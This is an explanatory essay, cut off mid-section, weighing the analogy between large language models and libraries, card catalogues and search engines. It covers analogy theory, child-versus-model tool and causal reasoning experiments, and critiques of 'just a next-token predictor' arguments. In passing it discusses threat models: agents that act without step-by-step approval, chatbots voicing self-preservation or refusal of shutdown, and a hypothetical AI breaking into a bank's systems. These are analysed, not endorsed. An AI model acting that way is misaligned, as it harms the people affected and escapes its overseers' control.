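# Comparing AI systems to libraries, card catalogues and search engines: what the analogy gets right and wrong

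## What is being compared, and how an argument from analogy works

A large language model (LLM) is a statistical model that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and usually train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. Since about 2022 some scholars have argued that an LLM belongs with the library, the card catalogue and the search engine, as a tool that gives people access to what others have written, and that anyone who fears it as an independent agent misunderstands what it is. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), written by a political scientist, a psychologist, a statistician and a sociologist, set out this view in the journal *Science*. The statistician, Shalizi (2025), put it more bluntly in a blog post, *On Feral Library Card Catalogs,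 or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, which likened the worry that LLMs will grow into uncontrollable general intelligences to nightmares about card catalogues going feral.

The other side replies that the comparison leaves out what people fear, which is software that takes a goal and works through it on a computer with nobody approving each step. A catalogue only points to a book. The fact that the software learned from a library's worth of text doesn't remove that worry.

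The two sides often have different machines in mind, so it helps to follow one harmless question, such as which garden plants tolerate salty soil, through four of them.

### One question, four systems

In a library with a card catalogue, the drawers hold a few cards for each book, giving its author, title, subject headings and place on the shelf. Librarians chose the books and local cataloguers chose the headings, though a critic writing in 2025 on The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about scholarly publishing, laments how much of that control libraries have since lost to vendors. These choices affect what readers find. The historian Dan Cohen, in his newsletter Humane Ingenuity, reminds scholars who dislike AI-assisted research that something has always stood between a reader and a large collection. Still, the catalogue only directs a gardener to a book. She has to fetch it, read it, decide whether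 its author knows anything about gardens, and choose whether to buy the plants.

A web search engine holds an index. Programs called crawlers follow links from page to page and copy what they find, and other software records which words occur where. Anyone can publish a page, and no librarian chooses which ones to include. The company's engineers write the ranking rules that put some pages at the top. The gardener gets a list of links with a line or two from each: a university's advice service, a nursery with stock to sell, a forum thread. She can see where each page comes from before deciding whether to believe it, and she still does the buying herself.

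A chatbot stores a very large set of numbers, called parameters, rather than documents or an index. Developers set these parameters by training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict text that people wrote. The training software feeds it a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word or word-fragment with what actually came next, and adjusts the parameters to make the correct one a little more probable. It repeats this across a large part of the public internet. The result is a compressed statistical summary of that writing, with much of the detail gone.

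A model that has only been pretrained is not much use to a gardener with a question, because it continues text and may not answer. In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, a 2026 magazine column against the idea that LLMs merely parrot text, the writer typed "who was the president in 1880" into the pretrained version of GPT-2, an old and small OpenAI model. It continued with an invented career for a president who resigned under fire. That is a reasonable continuation, since a question on the web is often followed by something other than its answer. The columnist admits that GPT-2 is weak even as a text predictor, but a better one might still follow the gardener's question with another question or a complaint about hydrangeas.

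Post-training covers the later stages of training, in which developers adjust the model towards answers or outcomes that people or automatic checks rate as good. Some of it teaches the model to follow instructions, and some is reinforcement learning, which makes highly rated outputs more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. Farrell and colleagues put the number of people supplying such ratings in the tens of thousands. Shalizi grants in a footnote that post-training aims, to some extent, at something other than faithfully copying the patterns in the training text. The International AI Safety Report finds that efforts to improve AI capabilities increasingly centre on post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

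When the gardener asks a chatbot, the selection depends on the company that gathered the text, the raters, the engineers who decided what to reward and, less directly, everyone who ever posted about coastal gardens. The chatbot composes a new paragraph recommending, say, sea thrift and sea holly, without a record of who first noticed that these plants survive salt. Some products do give sources. *Requirements for a Digital Library System* (2024) describes CORE-GPT, which turns a question into a keyword search and replies with a list of possibly relevant references. The paper presents this as the best way for libraries to use LLMs because the reader still gets the library's actual holdings. Neither design does anything further once the gardener closes the window.

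That is not true of the fourth system, an agent, which pursues a goal over several steps by choosing actions that affect the world outside it. Developers turn a chatbot into an agent by adding tool use. They train the model to write commands in a fixed text format at suitable moments, such as a command to run a search, open a page or press a button. An ordinary program detects each command, runs it, and adds the result to the text that the model is continuing. The model then writes the next command, and the process repeats until the task ends or something stops it.

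Now the gardener asks for six plants that will cope with salty soil, for under £40, delivered. The system may have exactly the same parameters as the chatbot, but it also has her card details and whatever it reads along the way, including the nursery's own sales copy. She gets an order confirmation and, some days later, a box. She set the goal, and perhaps pressed a button to confirm if the developers included one, but the software chose the shop and the plants and sent the order. The Argument's columnist describes a real case of software acting this way. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, found a screenshot of a crash on the columnist's computer, read the error message and repaired the code of a video game while its owner did other work.

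Philosophers often reserve the word "agent" for something with beliefs, desires and intentions, and this second meaning causes a lot of confusion. Shalizi uses it when he denies that LLMs are agents. He regards a prompt telling a model to "be an agent" as a way of getting the kind of text that would follow a description of one. He may be right about that, but an AI system can order plants and have them delivered whether or not it is an agent in this sense.

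### Judging the analogy

*Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) defines an analogy as a likeness between patterns of relations, which two sets of things can share even when the things themselves have little in common. It notes that analogies invite people to project conclusions from one side to the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives a standard form for this inference. A source resembles a target in certain known respects, and the source has some further feature, so the target has that feature too, or a similar one. The premises never guarantee the conclusion, and their support for it can range from strong to almost none.

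Here the source is the card catalogue, the target is the LLM, and the further feature is that nobody needs to fear it as an independent agent. In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse set out such arguments in two columns, one for the source and one for the target. The entries fall under three labels that go back to John Maynard Keynes: the positive analogy (accepted similarities), the negative analogy (accepted differences) and the neutral analogy (facts about the source that may or may not have a counterpart in the target). The further feature starts out as part of the neutral analogy.

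| | Card catalogue (source) | LLM (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Gives readers a way into writing by many other people | Does the same |
| Positive | Leaves out most of what the books contain | Loses much of the detail of its training text |
| Negative | Returns the location of a particular work | Returns newly composed text |
| Negative | Librarians make every entry | Training sets the numbers; nobody writes them one by one |
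| Neutral | Never does anything dangerous on its own | In dispute |

Counting similarities is a poor way to judge an analogy, although textbooks list "the more similarities, the stronger the analogy" among their rules of thumb. A run of British court cases described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a customer who fell ill from ginger beer with a dead snail in the bottle, because the maker could foresee the harm and the customer had no chance to examine the contents. Courts extended that duty to an engineering firm whose careless repairs led to the collapse of a lift, but not to a case in which a defective crane injured a workman. A crane resembles a lift much more than a bottle of ginger beer does, but the workman had been able to inspect the crane and knew of its defects, and the duty had depended on the lack of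 any such chance.

Hesse tried to capture this by requiring a causal link, in the source, between the known similarities and the feature one wants to carry over. She also required that no essential property of the source be among the known differences. In her view, the comparison of heat with a flowing fluid had to be abandoned once physicists found that heat is not conserved. Her causal rule is probably too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory and correctly guessed that pointed metal would attract lightning too, although he had no causal account linking those properties to the attraction.

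The philosopher Paul Bartha, whose 2010 theory starts from such difficulties, sets a looser requirement. In the source, the familiar case, the shared features must have a clear connection to the conclusion, whether causal, statistical or mathematical. There must also be no critical difference that would prevent the same connection from holding in the target.

A card catalogue is harmless because it takes no actions; only the reader acts after consulting it. A cabinet of blank cards would be just as harmless, which suggests that the catalogue's harmlessness has nothing to do with organising human writing. AI systems and card catalogues both organise human writing, but that similarity alone does not show that AI systems are harmless.

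The comparison's defenders provide a way to check this, because they class LLMs with bureaucracies as well as with libraries. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Farrell and Shalizi recall that provincial statistics in Maoist China exaggerated the harvests, that the central authorities took crops based on those figures, and that more than 30 million people starved. The statistics also organised information, but they did harm because officials who could seize grain acted on them.

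The argument holds up fairly well for a chatbot that only produces text, leaving aside what a wrong or persuasive answer may lead the gardener to do. For the agent, it fails on the one feature that made the catalogue safe. Shalizi maintains that LLMs have no goals, not even in the thin sense in which a thermostat has one. If that is true in whatever sense matters, safety might carry over even to a system that can spend money. But the argument then depends on the claim about goals, and the evidence for that claim has to come from LLMs. Card catalogues can only illustrate it. John Norton, another philosopher of science, holds that all analogies are justified by particular facts about the thing in question, not by a general rule. Bartha (2020) agrees that no universal formula exists. The agent that buys plants may still be safe, but a failed analogy doesn't support that conclusion.

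### Three conclusions drawn from one comparison

Much of the heat in this dispute comes from people using the catalogue to argue for different things.

Some writers use the comparison to say what LLMs are. Farrell and colleagues call them cultural technologies, which change how people pass information to one another, and also social technologies, which coordinate many people, as markets do. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) named the library half of this view "bibliotechnism". They argued that anyone who holds it must accept that an LLM's words get their meaning only from earlier human writing, as a photocopied page refers to Shakespeare only because a biographer once did. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) counts LLMs as both products of cultural evolution and new agents, rather than choosing between the two. The question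 of what LLMs are also affects how people describe them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's advice to write that a system's output contains the answer, instead of that the system knows it.

Others use the comparison to think about present harms, and here it does well by Bartha's standard. Farrell and Shalizi give the example of nineteenth-century Chicago, where grain merchants sorted wheat into a few broad grades so that buyers did not have to inspect every load. Elevator owners learned to blend just enough good grain into poor grain to reach a higher-priced grade, and the farmers who had sold to them felt robbed but could not say how. The crude categories produced the unfairness, and LLMs also summarize crudely. Developers train them to do well on average, which makes them do worse on cases that are rare in the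 training text. A gardener with an unusual problem, such as road salt on heavy clay, may get the answer to the usual one. Farrell and colleagues write that the analogy "increases rather than decreases" the potential impact of LLMs.

The third use of the analogy, which includes the feral catalogue, is about future catastrophe. In Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell distinguishes how soon AI will have widespread consequences from whether those consequences will involve a superintelligent AI with an agenda of its own. Comparisons with print and grain grades are relevant to the effects of a new technology, but they provide very little evidence on the second question. They are especially weak support for a firm "no", because by the textbook rules an analogy supports a modest conclusion better than a bold one and gets weaker the less we know about either side.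 When the philosopher Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that the planets might have life because of their likeness to Earth, he claimed only that the idea was "not unreasonable", and John Stuart Mill still seems to have thought that people knew too little about the planets for the argument to work.

The formal papers make weaker claims about AI agency than Shalizi's feral catalogue blog post does. Farrell and colleagues deny that making LLMs bigger will turn them into agents, but they allow that future systems of another kind might be agents. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay calls it a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making, and its conclusion says that it is not trying to predict the future. Shalizi notes in his post that his co-authors are not to blame for what he says there.

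## The case that large models are catalogues of human culture, not agents

The view took shape in research on small children. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, studies how children work out what causes what, and in July 2022 she wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* about what AI still couldn't do. Within a year Shalizi had named her position "Gopnikism". In her essay *Stone Soup AI*, which the programmer Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, she argues that it is a mistake to picture a language or vision model as an individual intelligent agent comparable with a person. She groups such models with writing, print, libraries, search engines and Wikipedia, which give people access to what other people have made or found out.

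The longer argument depends on the difference between passing knowledge on and discovering it. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, point out that people do both from a very early age. Children copy adults so faithfully that they repeat steps that don't contribute to the result, which psychologists call overimitation. They also experiment, and change their minds when the world doesn't behave as they expected. Copying spreads a discovery easily, but only after someone has made it.

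On this account, an LLM only copies. Training rewards it for predicting text, and that objective does not require it to check the text against the world. Yiu and colleagues object to calling a model's false statements "hallucinations" because the word implies that the system normally tells true from false. They grant that copying can produce some novelty. For example, someone who knows that a two-foot ladder reaches one shelf can infer that a taller ladder will reach a higher one. Yiu and colleagues call this interpolation, a small step within what people already know, and they doubt that a model trained only on existing text can go much further.

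### The compass and the teapot

They tested this with a question about tools. They gave people a goal without the usual means of reaching it, such as drawing a circle without a compass, and offered a choice of objects: a ruler, a teapot with a round bottom, or a stove. Most people associate the ruler with compasses, but it won't draw a circle, whereas tracing round the teapot will. They called this the innovation task. In the imitation task, they showed the same objects and asked which one goes best with a compass. The right answer there is the ruler.

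The participants were 42 children aged three to seven, who watched animations of each scene, and 30 adults. Five language models got the problems as text. The models' answers sometimes changed with the order of the options, so the researchers ran every problem in all six orders and averaged the scores.

| | Imitation: which goes with the usual tool? | Innovation: which would do the job? |
|---|---|---|
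| Children aged 3–7 | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

The bottom right-hand figure is well below the 33% or so that guessing among three objects would score, so something was steering text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, away from the useful object. The paper attributes this to models choosing the object that often appears alongside the missing tool in text. GPT-4 mostly avoided this, but the team couldn't tell whether that was because of its training on images or its post-training.

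These scores date from early 2023. The preprint, *Imitation versus Innovation*, came out that May, two months after GPT-4's release, and the published title ends with a cautious "(Yet)". Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, also question how the team interpreted the scores. Children trailed adults by 10.5 points and GPT-4 trailed children by 9.3, yet the team did not conclude from the gap between children and adults that children struggle with tool innovation.

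Gjerde and colleagues then wrote 20 new problems, to keep models from relying on examples in their training text, and added a second decoy to each. When GPT-4o could only name its choice, it scored 12 to 14 points lower than a group of 100 British adults. When it was asked to assess each object before choosing, the gap shrank to less than a point. In a second experiment with nearly 300 adults, people scored 88.2% and GPT-4o scored 86.0% with the same instruction. With nine objects to choose from, and without that instruction, GPT-4o fell to 71.0% and people to 79.1%.

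One problem asked for a way to carry water without a glass, and the right object was a swimming cap. GPT-4o got it right every time, but GPT-3.5 did so only one time in ten. GPT-3.5's explanation mentioned that a swimming cap keeps water out, but not that an upturned one would keep water in. Both models did very badly on a problem about cutting a cucumber into cubes, where the right object was a ruler and 80% of people thought of it. Their answers ruled out the ruler because it isn't sharp. The researchers suspect that it may be hard to know a ruler will work without having handled such things, which arguably supports Gopnik's view.

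The retest included no children, and its best models date from 2024. *CreativityBench* (May 2026) tested newer models on a harder problem, identifying which part of an object would do the job and by what physical mechanism. Ten leading models could often pick a plausible object but then failed to identify the part and the mechanism. So on problems much like the teapot one, at least one model, given the right instruction, had nearly matched adults by 2024, but two years later models still had trouble working out how the object would do the job.

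Yiu and colleagues also used a "blicket detector", a virtual machine that lights up and plays music when certain blocks go on it. Sometimes one right block is enough, and sometimes it takes two together. Both the machine and the word are new, so nobody can rely on what they have heard about light switches. Four-year-olds played with the machine and worked out which blocks were blickets. The researchers then described the children's trials in words to ChatGPT and two Google models, PaLM and LaMDA, and asked questions such as whether the red block was a blicket. The models didn't find the rule. In some cases they behaved like a catalogue, citing the team's own published blicket papers as the source of their answers.

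Later work complicates this result. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which agents built on language models found the one-block rules but missed the two-block ones. Human adults, unlike young children, tend to make the same mistake. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) adds that the adults who failed in earlier studies had only watched the evidence, and that letting adults choose their own tests changed their performance substantially. The models of 2023 had also only read about someone else's trials, which may explain some of their failure. This supports Gopnik's belief that learning about causes depends on acting, but leaves open how a model would do if it could run the trials itself.

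### A probability model of text

In *Science*, Farrell and colleagues base their case more on what an LLM is than on test scores. People and other animals perceive a changing world, act on it, build and revise models of it, and set themselves new goals. An LLM, they write, estimates how probable long sequences of words are and generates text from those estimates. They argue that more data and computing power will not turn it into an agent. People have always used invented characters to pass on information, and the article treats friendly chatbots as another example, alongside Hercules, Anansi and Peter Rabbit.

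Shalizi's blog post supplies the statistics behind this, and they are simple enough to follow in full. Break the training text into words or word-fragments and number them from 1 to T. The model, with its parameters θ, gives each one a probability that depends on what came before it. Developers look for the parameters that make the text as a whole as probable as possible, a procedure statisticians call maximum likelihood. Because probabilities multiply, it is easier to add up their logarithms, and the quantity to maximize is

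$$\ell(\theta)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Suppose the words "sea holly likes" occur 100 times in the training text, followed 70 times by "sand" and 30 times by "clay". A model that gives these continuations probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 scores −0.61 on average. A model that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 scores −0.76, because it gave "clay" such a low probability the 30 times it appeared. The best possible score goes to the model that matches the actual frequencies. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper", and it is why Shalizi can say that fitting an LLM means, by design, trying to match the patterns of its corpus. The score doesn't depend on which soil sea holly actually likes, so the best-scoring model would still give "clay" a probability of 0.3 even if sea holly grew badly in it.

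A prompt then conditions the distribution. Write c for the prompt and y for a possible continuation:

$$p_\theta(y \mid c)=\frac{p_\theta(c,y)}{p_\theta(c)}$$

The probability that y follows c is the share of the model's total probability for texts beginning with c that belongs to those continuing with y. The software samples the output from this distribution one word at a time, adding each word to the text before drawing the next.

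Most prompts are new. The gardener's exact question about road salt on heavy clay may appear nowhere in the training text, in which case a plain table of past frequencies would have nothing to return. An LLM can still respond because it smooths: it treats different-looking passages as similar, so questions about sea spray or sandy clay can shape the reply. Shalizi regards attention, which current LLMs use to weigh earlier words against one another, as a version of kernel smoothing, an old statistical method that estimates a value from nearby cases. Smoothing also ignores some distinctions, which is one reason the models lose detail.

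He isn't convinced that neural networks are essential to any of this. He would like to see someone try "Large Lempel-Ziv", a scaled-up version of a file-compression algorithm, though he accepts that it might work less well. His argument applies to any machine that learns the distribution of a large body of text, whatever its internal design.

If a prompt begins "You are an autonomous agent, and your goal is...", then by the rule above the software samples from the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent. Shalizi insists that producing such text is different from being an agent. On this view, a chatbot that gives a chilling speech about self-preservation is reproducing a pattern from science fiction.

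Farrell describes a related account with some enthusiasm in Programmable Mutter's *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* In this account, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan and two co-authors treat everything a chatbot says as role play. Their example is the game of twenty questions, in which a person thinks of an object and then answers questions about it. An LLM starts with no object in mind. Each answer narrows the range of things that would fit, and at the end it names one of them. A rogue AI that attacks people to protect itself is a stock character, so the right prompt will get a chatbot to play one, but there is no schemer behind the role. Yet Farrell also says that this account explains how software can bring a whole body of culture to life "for agentic purposes". A role can have consequences if a program acts on what the chatbot says.

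The derivation describes pretraining. After post-training, a chatbot's output is no longer a sample of what people on the internet would have written next. Shalizi could restate his point with the new distribution, since the output is still sampled conditional on a prompt. His claim that LLMs aren't reasoning or planning systems either goes beyond the formula, because maximum likelihood defines the training objective but leaves open how a network meets it.

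Shalizi suspects that he was among the last students whose teachers routinely showed them how to use a paper card catalogue. Card catalogues, like LLMs, put inquirers in touch with the works of other minds, he writes, and fearing that LLMs will grow into uncontrollable general intelligences makes "about as much sense as if I'd had nightmares about card catalogs going feral". The joke has a serious point about growth. Nobody expects a catalogue with ten times as many cards to start wanting things. If an LLM is the same sort of object, making it larger won't give it wants either, and anyone who expects otherwise needs to explain where they would come from. Shalizi thinks people skip this explanation because the story of computers becoming powerful minds is so old. He notes that the joke in which someone asks a supercomputer whether there is a god, and it answers "There is now", goes back to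 the 1950s, when computers could do very little.

Shalizi sees value in such a catalogue. In the same post, he borrows the historian Jacques Barzun's 1959 distinction between intelligence, which belongs to a person and dies with them, and intellect, the stock of habits, signs and methods that a society stores up. Inventing the alphabet took intelligence, and now millions of people who could never have invented it learn it. On this view, LLMs offer stored intellect because they have absorbed nearly every formula and template that people write with. *Aware of All Internet Traditions* (Shalizi, 2026), a talk from that March, later describes generative AI as the mechanization of tradition. He finds nothing shameful in formulas. Scientific papers follow them closely, which lets readers find the list of reagents quickly.

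### Why markets and bureaucracies join the library

In their *Science* article, Farrell and colleagues write that library catalogues, internet search and Wikipedia summarize what people know, whereas large models also reorganize and reconstruct it. They don't describe an LLM as only a catalogue, and they cite markets and states as precedents for these models.

The economist Friedrich Hayek saw a price as a summary. A buyer doesn't need to know which mine flooded or which railway went on strike, because the price reflects it. An election result summarizes millions of opinions, and gross domestic product summarizes an economy. Such summaries are lossy, meaning that they are incomplete and selective, and nobody can reconstruct the original detail from them. This makes them usable but also dangerous. Before 2008, central banks steered by a few variables and paid little attention to the housing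 market, where trouble was building up. Market prices may leave out the harm done by carbon emissions unless a government taxes them.

An LLM is lossy in the same sense. In the *New Yorker* in 2023, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web. JPEG is a picture format that saves space by discarding detail the eye will probably not miss. When someone opens the file, the software fills the gaps with a plausible reconstruction, and a blurred photograph of a page may still look like a page. The comparison helps explain why an LLM can say something sensible about nearly everything but gets details wrong. Farrell and colleagues adopt it, and they also liken the relation between a model and its training text to that between a government statistic and the population it describes.

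The grouping also has a history. Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist who was one of the founders of AI, preferred to call the field "complex information processing", and he applied the idea to offices and markets as well as computers. Shalizi retells how Simon and Allen Newell first ran their theorem-proving program, the Logic Theorist, in January 1956. The computer was on back order, so they wrote the subroutines on index cards and handed them to Simon's wife, his three children and some graduate students. Each person carried out one card's instructions when another card called for it, and together they proved the theorems as a group that could be described as either a computer or an organization.

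On this view, LLMs are therefore a social technology as well as a cultural one. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter unknowingly enters a relationship with thousands of earlier applicants and with the raters who marked the model's drafts. Farrell and Shalizi develop the idea in their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Social Technology*, where they note that researchers with the right access can trace an output back to particular source texts. They call a lossy summary a coarse-graining, and their examples extend well beyond computers. Macaques, for instance, signal submission to one another, which gives the troop a rough agreed ranking and saves each animal from remembering every fight.

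Farrell and Shalizi use this comparison to answer people who expect a superhuman system to take over the work of government. Those people assume that officials garble orders on their way down and that software will carry them out exactly. Farrell and Shalizi reply that much of what officials do is choose between aims that have no common measure. The American agency that ran public works in the Depression, for example, had to weigh stimulating the economy against getting immediate help to the unemployed. A machine can maximize a number, but someone has to decide how much of one aim is worth giving up for the other, and that is a political question. They also argue that LLMs aren't optimizers. Optimizers adjust an LLM's parameters during training, but that doesn't make the LLM itself an optimizer, and they cite a 2026 paper finding that longer reasoning tends to turn LLMs into "hot messes".

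They are equally measured about what AI can do for dictatorships. A government that wants AI to predict unrest needs examples of unrest to train it on, but its own police have been suppressing them. If senior Chinese officials judge their juniors by LLM-written reports, the juniors may write documents to suit the LLM, much as they now adjust economic figures. The two authors tentatively expect bureaucracies that use LLMs to be harder to control than either enthusiasts or critics suppose.

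Comparing large models to markets and bureaucracies strengthens the case that they are not agents, but it also makes them look less harmless than a card catalogue. Farrell and Shalizi wrote in the *Economist* in 2023 that people have "lived among shoggoths for centuries". Shoggoths are shapeless servants in an H. P. Lovecraft story that rise against their masters, and AI engineers had borrowed them as an image for LLMs. Farrell and Shalizi meant markets and bureaucracies, which have no intentions but can still ruin people. Farrell returns to the passage in Programmable Mutter, along with an older essay in which Shalizi credits these systems with a "drive" to expand, for lack of a less human word. Both accept that a system without a mind can do great damage, but they deny that an LLM has a mind of its own. They expect the trouble with LLMs to resemble the trouble with markets and bureaucracies,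 which societies have partly contained with such things as libel law, deposit insurance and peer review.

### What the authors leave open

None of the researchers who make this case thinks LLMs are a minor invention. Yiu and colleagues say there is a good argument that early printing contributed to the Reformation, and they hold later printing responsible for the best parts of the American Revolution and the worst parts of the French one. Farrell and colleagues expect power to shift from people who supply the data to people who can deploy the models, and they see an obvious worry that office workers' jobs will disappear as typists' jobs did. They don't know whether culture will become more uniform. Max Weber feared that bureaucracy would make everything uniform, while John Stuart Mill hoped that trade would acquaint people with other ways of living. A model built to do well on average tends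 towards the uniformity Weber feared, though several models with different outlooks, set to argue with one another, might make culture more varied.

They also don't claim that no machine could ever be an agent. Farrell and colleagues see no reason in principle why an artificial system couldn't seek the truth about the world as people do, since human brains manage it. Some robots already try, but in March 2025 they judged these robots to be far from human abilities. Yiu and colleagues say they weren't looking for a "gotcha" test to settle whether LLMs are intelligent agents. They also tried the blicket problem on two reinforcement-learning programs, which learn by acting and seeing what happens. They consider such programs closer in kind to a child than an LLM is, but found them extremely limited, even after training on every type of rule the blicket machine could follow.

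That distinction is less sharp for an LLM whose post-training includes reinforcement learning. Farrell and colleagues treat reinforcement learning as another way for human judgement to enter the model, through the people who rate its answers. But when the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether code runs, the model's parameters change in response to a test of its output rather than a person's rating. By Gopnik's own division, that is at least a step from copying towards finding out.

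## The reply that what a model is made of does not settle what it can do

Shalizi's critics can accept everything he writes about how developers build an LLM and still dispute his further claim, in the feral catalogue post, that LLMs "aren't reasoning systems, or planning systems". He calls appearances to the contrary "embers of autoregression", traces of next-word prediction. People who fear AI are worried about what the finished system can do, and his description of how it is built does not settle that.

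### "Justaism"

The best-known name for this mistake, "justaism", comes from Aaronson (2024), a theoretical computer scientist who was then working part-time at OpenAI. In *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, a talk he posted on his blog, he mocked justaism as a religion. Its believers hold that GPT is "justa" next-token predictor (a token is a word or word-fragment), function approximator, gigantic autocomplete or stochastic parrot, and conclude that AI taking over from humanity is "justa" science-fiction fantasy. Each label has some truth in it, but the conclusion doesn't follow from any of them.

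Aaronson thinks people keep confusing the question of whether AIs will ever truly think, rather than only appear to, with the question of whether they will outperform people at every task, take over from them or threaten their existence. Someone could answer yes to either and no to the other. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 whether or not it was thinking. When a commenter insisted that GPT only seems to interpret, learn and judge, Aaronson replied that it would then only seem to change civilization.

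A reader, Seth Finkelstein, objected that the joke confuses having an economic and cultural impact with turning everyone into paperclips, the stock example of an AI pursuing a pointless goal at humanity's expense. Aaronson answered that the crude arguments he was mocking dominate large parts of linguistics, cognitive science and AI ethics, and that he couldn't cover everything in an hour's talk. His point about the talk is fair, but defenders of the catalogue comparison rely on Finkelstein's distinction. Farrell and colleagues also expect great changes, but not from a machine with an agenda, so arguing that the changes will be real doesn't answer them.

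Aaronson's two questions are more useful than his joke because they help to sort Shalizi's denials. We can leave open whether a machine has beliefs and desires in the full sense, as we could for the agent that bought plants. Planning is different because a system that couldn't plan would be much less dangerous than one that could, and people can test whether it plans.

### Simple objectives and complicated systems

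Three psychologists, Hussain, Mata and Wulff, take up Aaronson's word in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* (2025). They first reject the argument that a system with such a simple training objective can't be doing anything as complex as thinking. By the same reasoning, they say, people are "just next-child producers", because evolution selected for leaving descendants. Yet people can do algebra. The comparison works even if evolution is not much like LLM training, because one counterexample refutes the general rule that simple objectives produce simple systems.

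Arithmetic is a case where the rule fails. There are 810,000 ways to add one three-digit number to another. A model could store the answer to every such sum in its training text, or it could learn a procedure for adding digits and carrying. Both methods can get the same score on those sums under the formula Shalizi uses. For a sum that wasn't in the text, a model with only stored answers has to estimate from similar sums, while the procedure gives the answer. The training objective doesn't determine which method a particular network learns, so finding out requires examining or testing the network.

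Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, use the term "Redescription Fallacy" for denying that a system has an ability just because one can describe its workings in humbler terms. A piano is a collection of hammers striking strings, but it can still produce harmony. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deflating Deflationism* that predicting the next word isn't really a single task. Completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a small exercise in logic, and a broad collection of text contains many such exercises. A model may fail to learn logic from them, but the objective of predicting the next word doesn't imply that it will.

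Grzankowski and colleagues, two of whom work at Google, also explain when a system's history does count against it. The explanation from training must be incompatible with the one it is meant to replace, and it must be the better of the two. Reports of inner experience are a plausible case. A model trained on many human descriptions of pain will produce such descriptions whether or not it feels any, so they are poor evidence that it does. Similarly, Shalizi's appeal to science fiction is a good explanation of a chatbot's speech about refusing to be switched off. But this is a reason to discount what a model says about itself, and a much weaker reason to discount what it does. For example, a model that breaks into a bank's computers has still done so even if it learned the steps from a forum.

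Hussain and colleagues also reject the claim that LLMs can't think because they are machines and thinking is, by definition, something humans do. They call this argument logically valid but unproductive, since researchers learned a good deal about animals once they stopped reserving emotion and self-awareness for people. The main defenders of the catalogue comparison make a different argument, that LLMs don't discover things by acting on the world, and Hussain and colleagues exempt critics who offer substantive theoretical arguments of this kind. Their rebuttal therefore answers Shalizi's bluntest sentences but doesn't address most of Gopnik's case.

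### Levels, and the parallel with brains

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks that talk of "just" predicting text confuses levels of explanation. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, his 2026 reply in Astral Codex Ten to critics of The Argument's column, compares how people and AIs learn. Evolution shaped the human genome, which gives each person ways of learning from experience. According to predictive coding theory, the most powerful of these is the brain's constant prediction of its next sensations. Someone who meets a tiger, for example, predicts better if she knows that tigers pounce. For AIs, the companies that build them take the place of evolution, and next-token prediction takes the place of predicting sensations. In both cases the learning builds structures that carry out the tasks. Someone doing a maths problem thinks about steps such as carrying the one, not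 about reproduction, and she doesn't feel that she is predicting anything.

He supports this with a finding from Anthropic about how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The model has to track how many characters the line already holds and compare that with how many it can hold. Giving every possible count its own dimension would take a hundred dimensions for a hundred-character line, while a single number that rises with the count would be too imprecise. The network instead represents the counts as coiled curves in a six-dimensional space, which it rotates to compare the two quantities. Alexander admits that his understanding of the details is shaky. Counting characters is also very different from planning a burglary, but this was a next-token task, and training on prediction had produced a method of measuring and comparing.

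The comparison between LLMs and brains is also an analogy, and should meet the same standard as the comparison with card catalogues. By Bartha's test, it holds only if learning through prediction is what produces thought in people and no critical difference breaks that connection in LLMs. The first condition depends on predictive coding, which is a theory, though Alexander says neuroscientists increasingly favour it. The second may fail because a child predicts a world that responds to her actions, whereas a model in pretraining predicts text that is already finished. Hussain and colleagues concede something similar, that the environment in which people evolved may have been richer than online text and that competition for resources may have mattered.

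Alexander calls the parallel very close but "not exact". If the theory is right, brains show that a system can learn by prediction and also think. Concluding from this that LLMs think relies on the comparison with brains about as heavily as Shalizi relies on the one with card catalogues.

### What post-training adds

Kelsey Piper, who wrote the column in The Argument, instead accepts that "text predictor" was once a fair description but denies that it fits today's products. When she repeated her question about the president in 1880 and told the pretrained GPT-2 to answer in iambic pentameter, it produced a story about a Mrs. Taylor. An instruction-trained chatbot attempted the verse and correctly named Rutherford B. Hayes. She concludes that almost all the intelligent behaviour people see in AI comes from the work done after pretraining.

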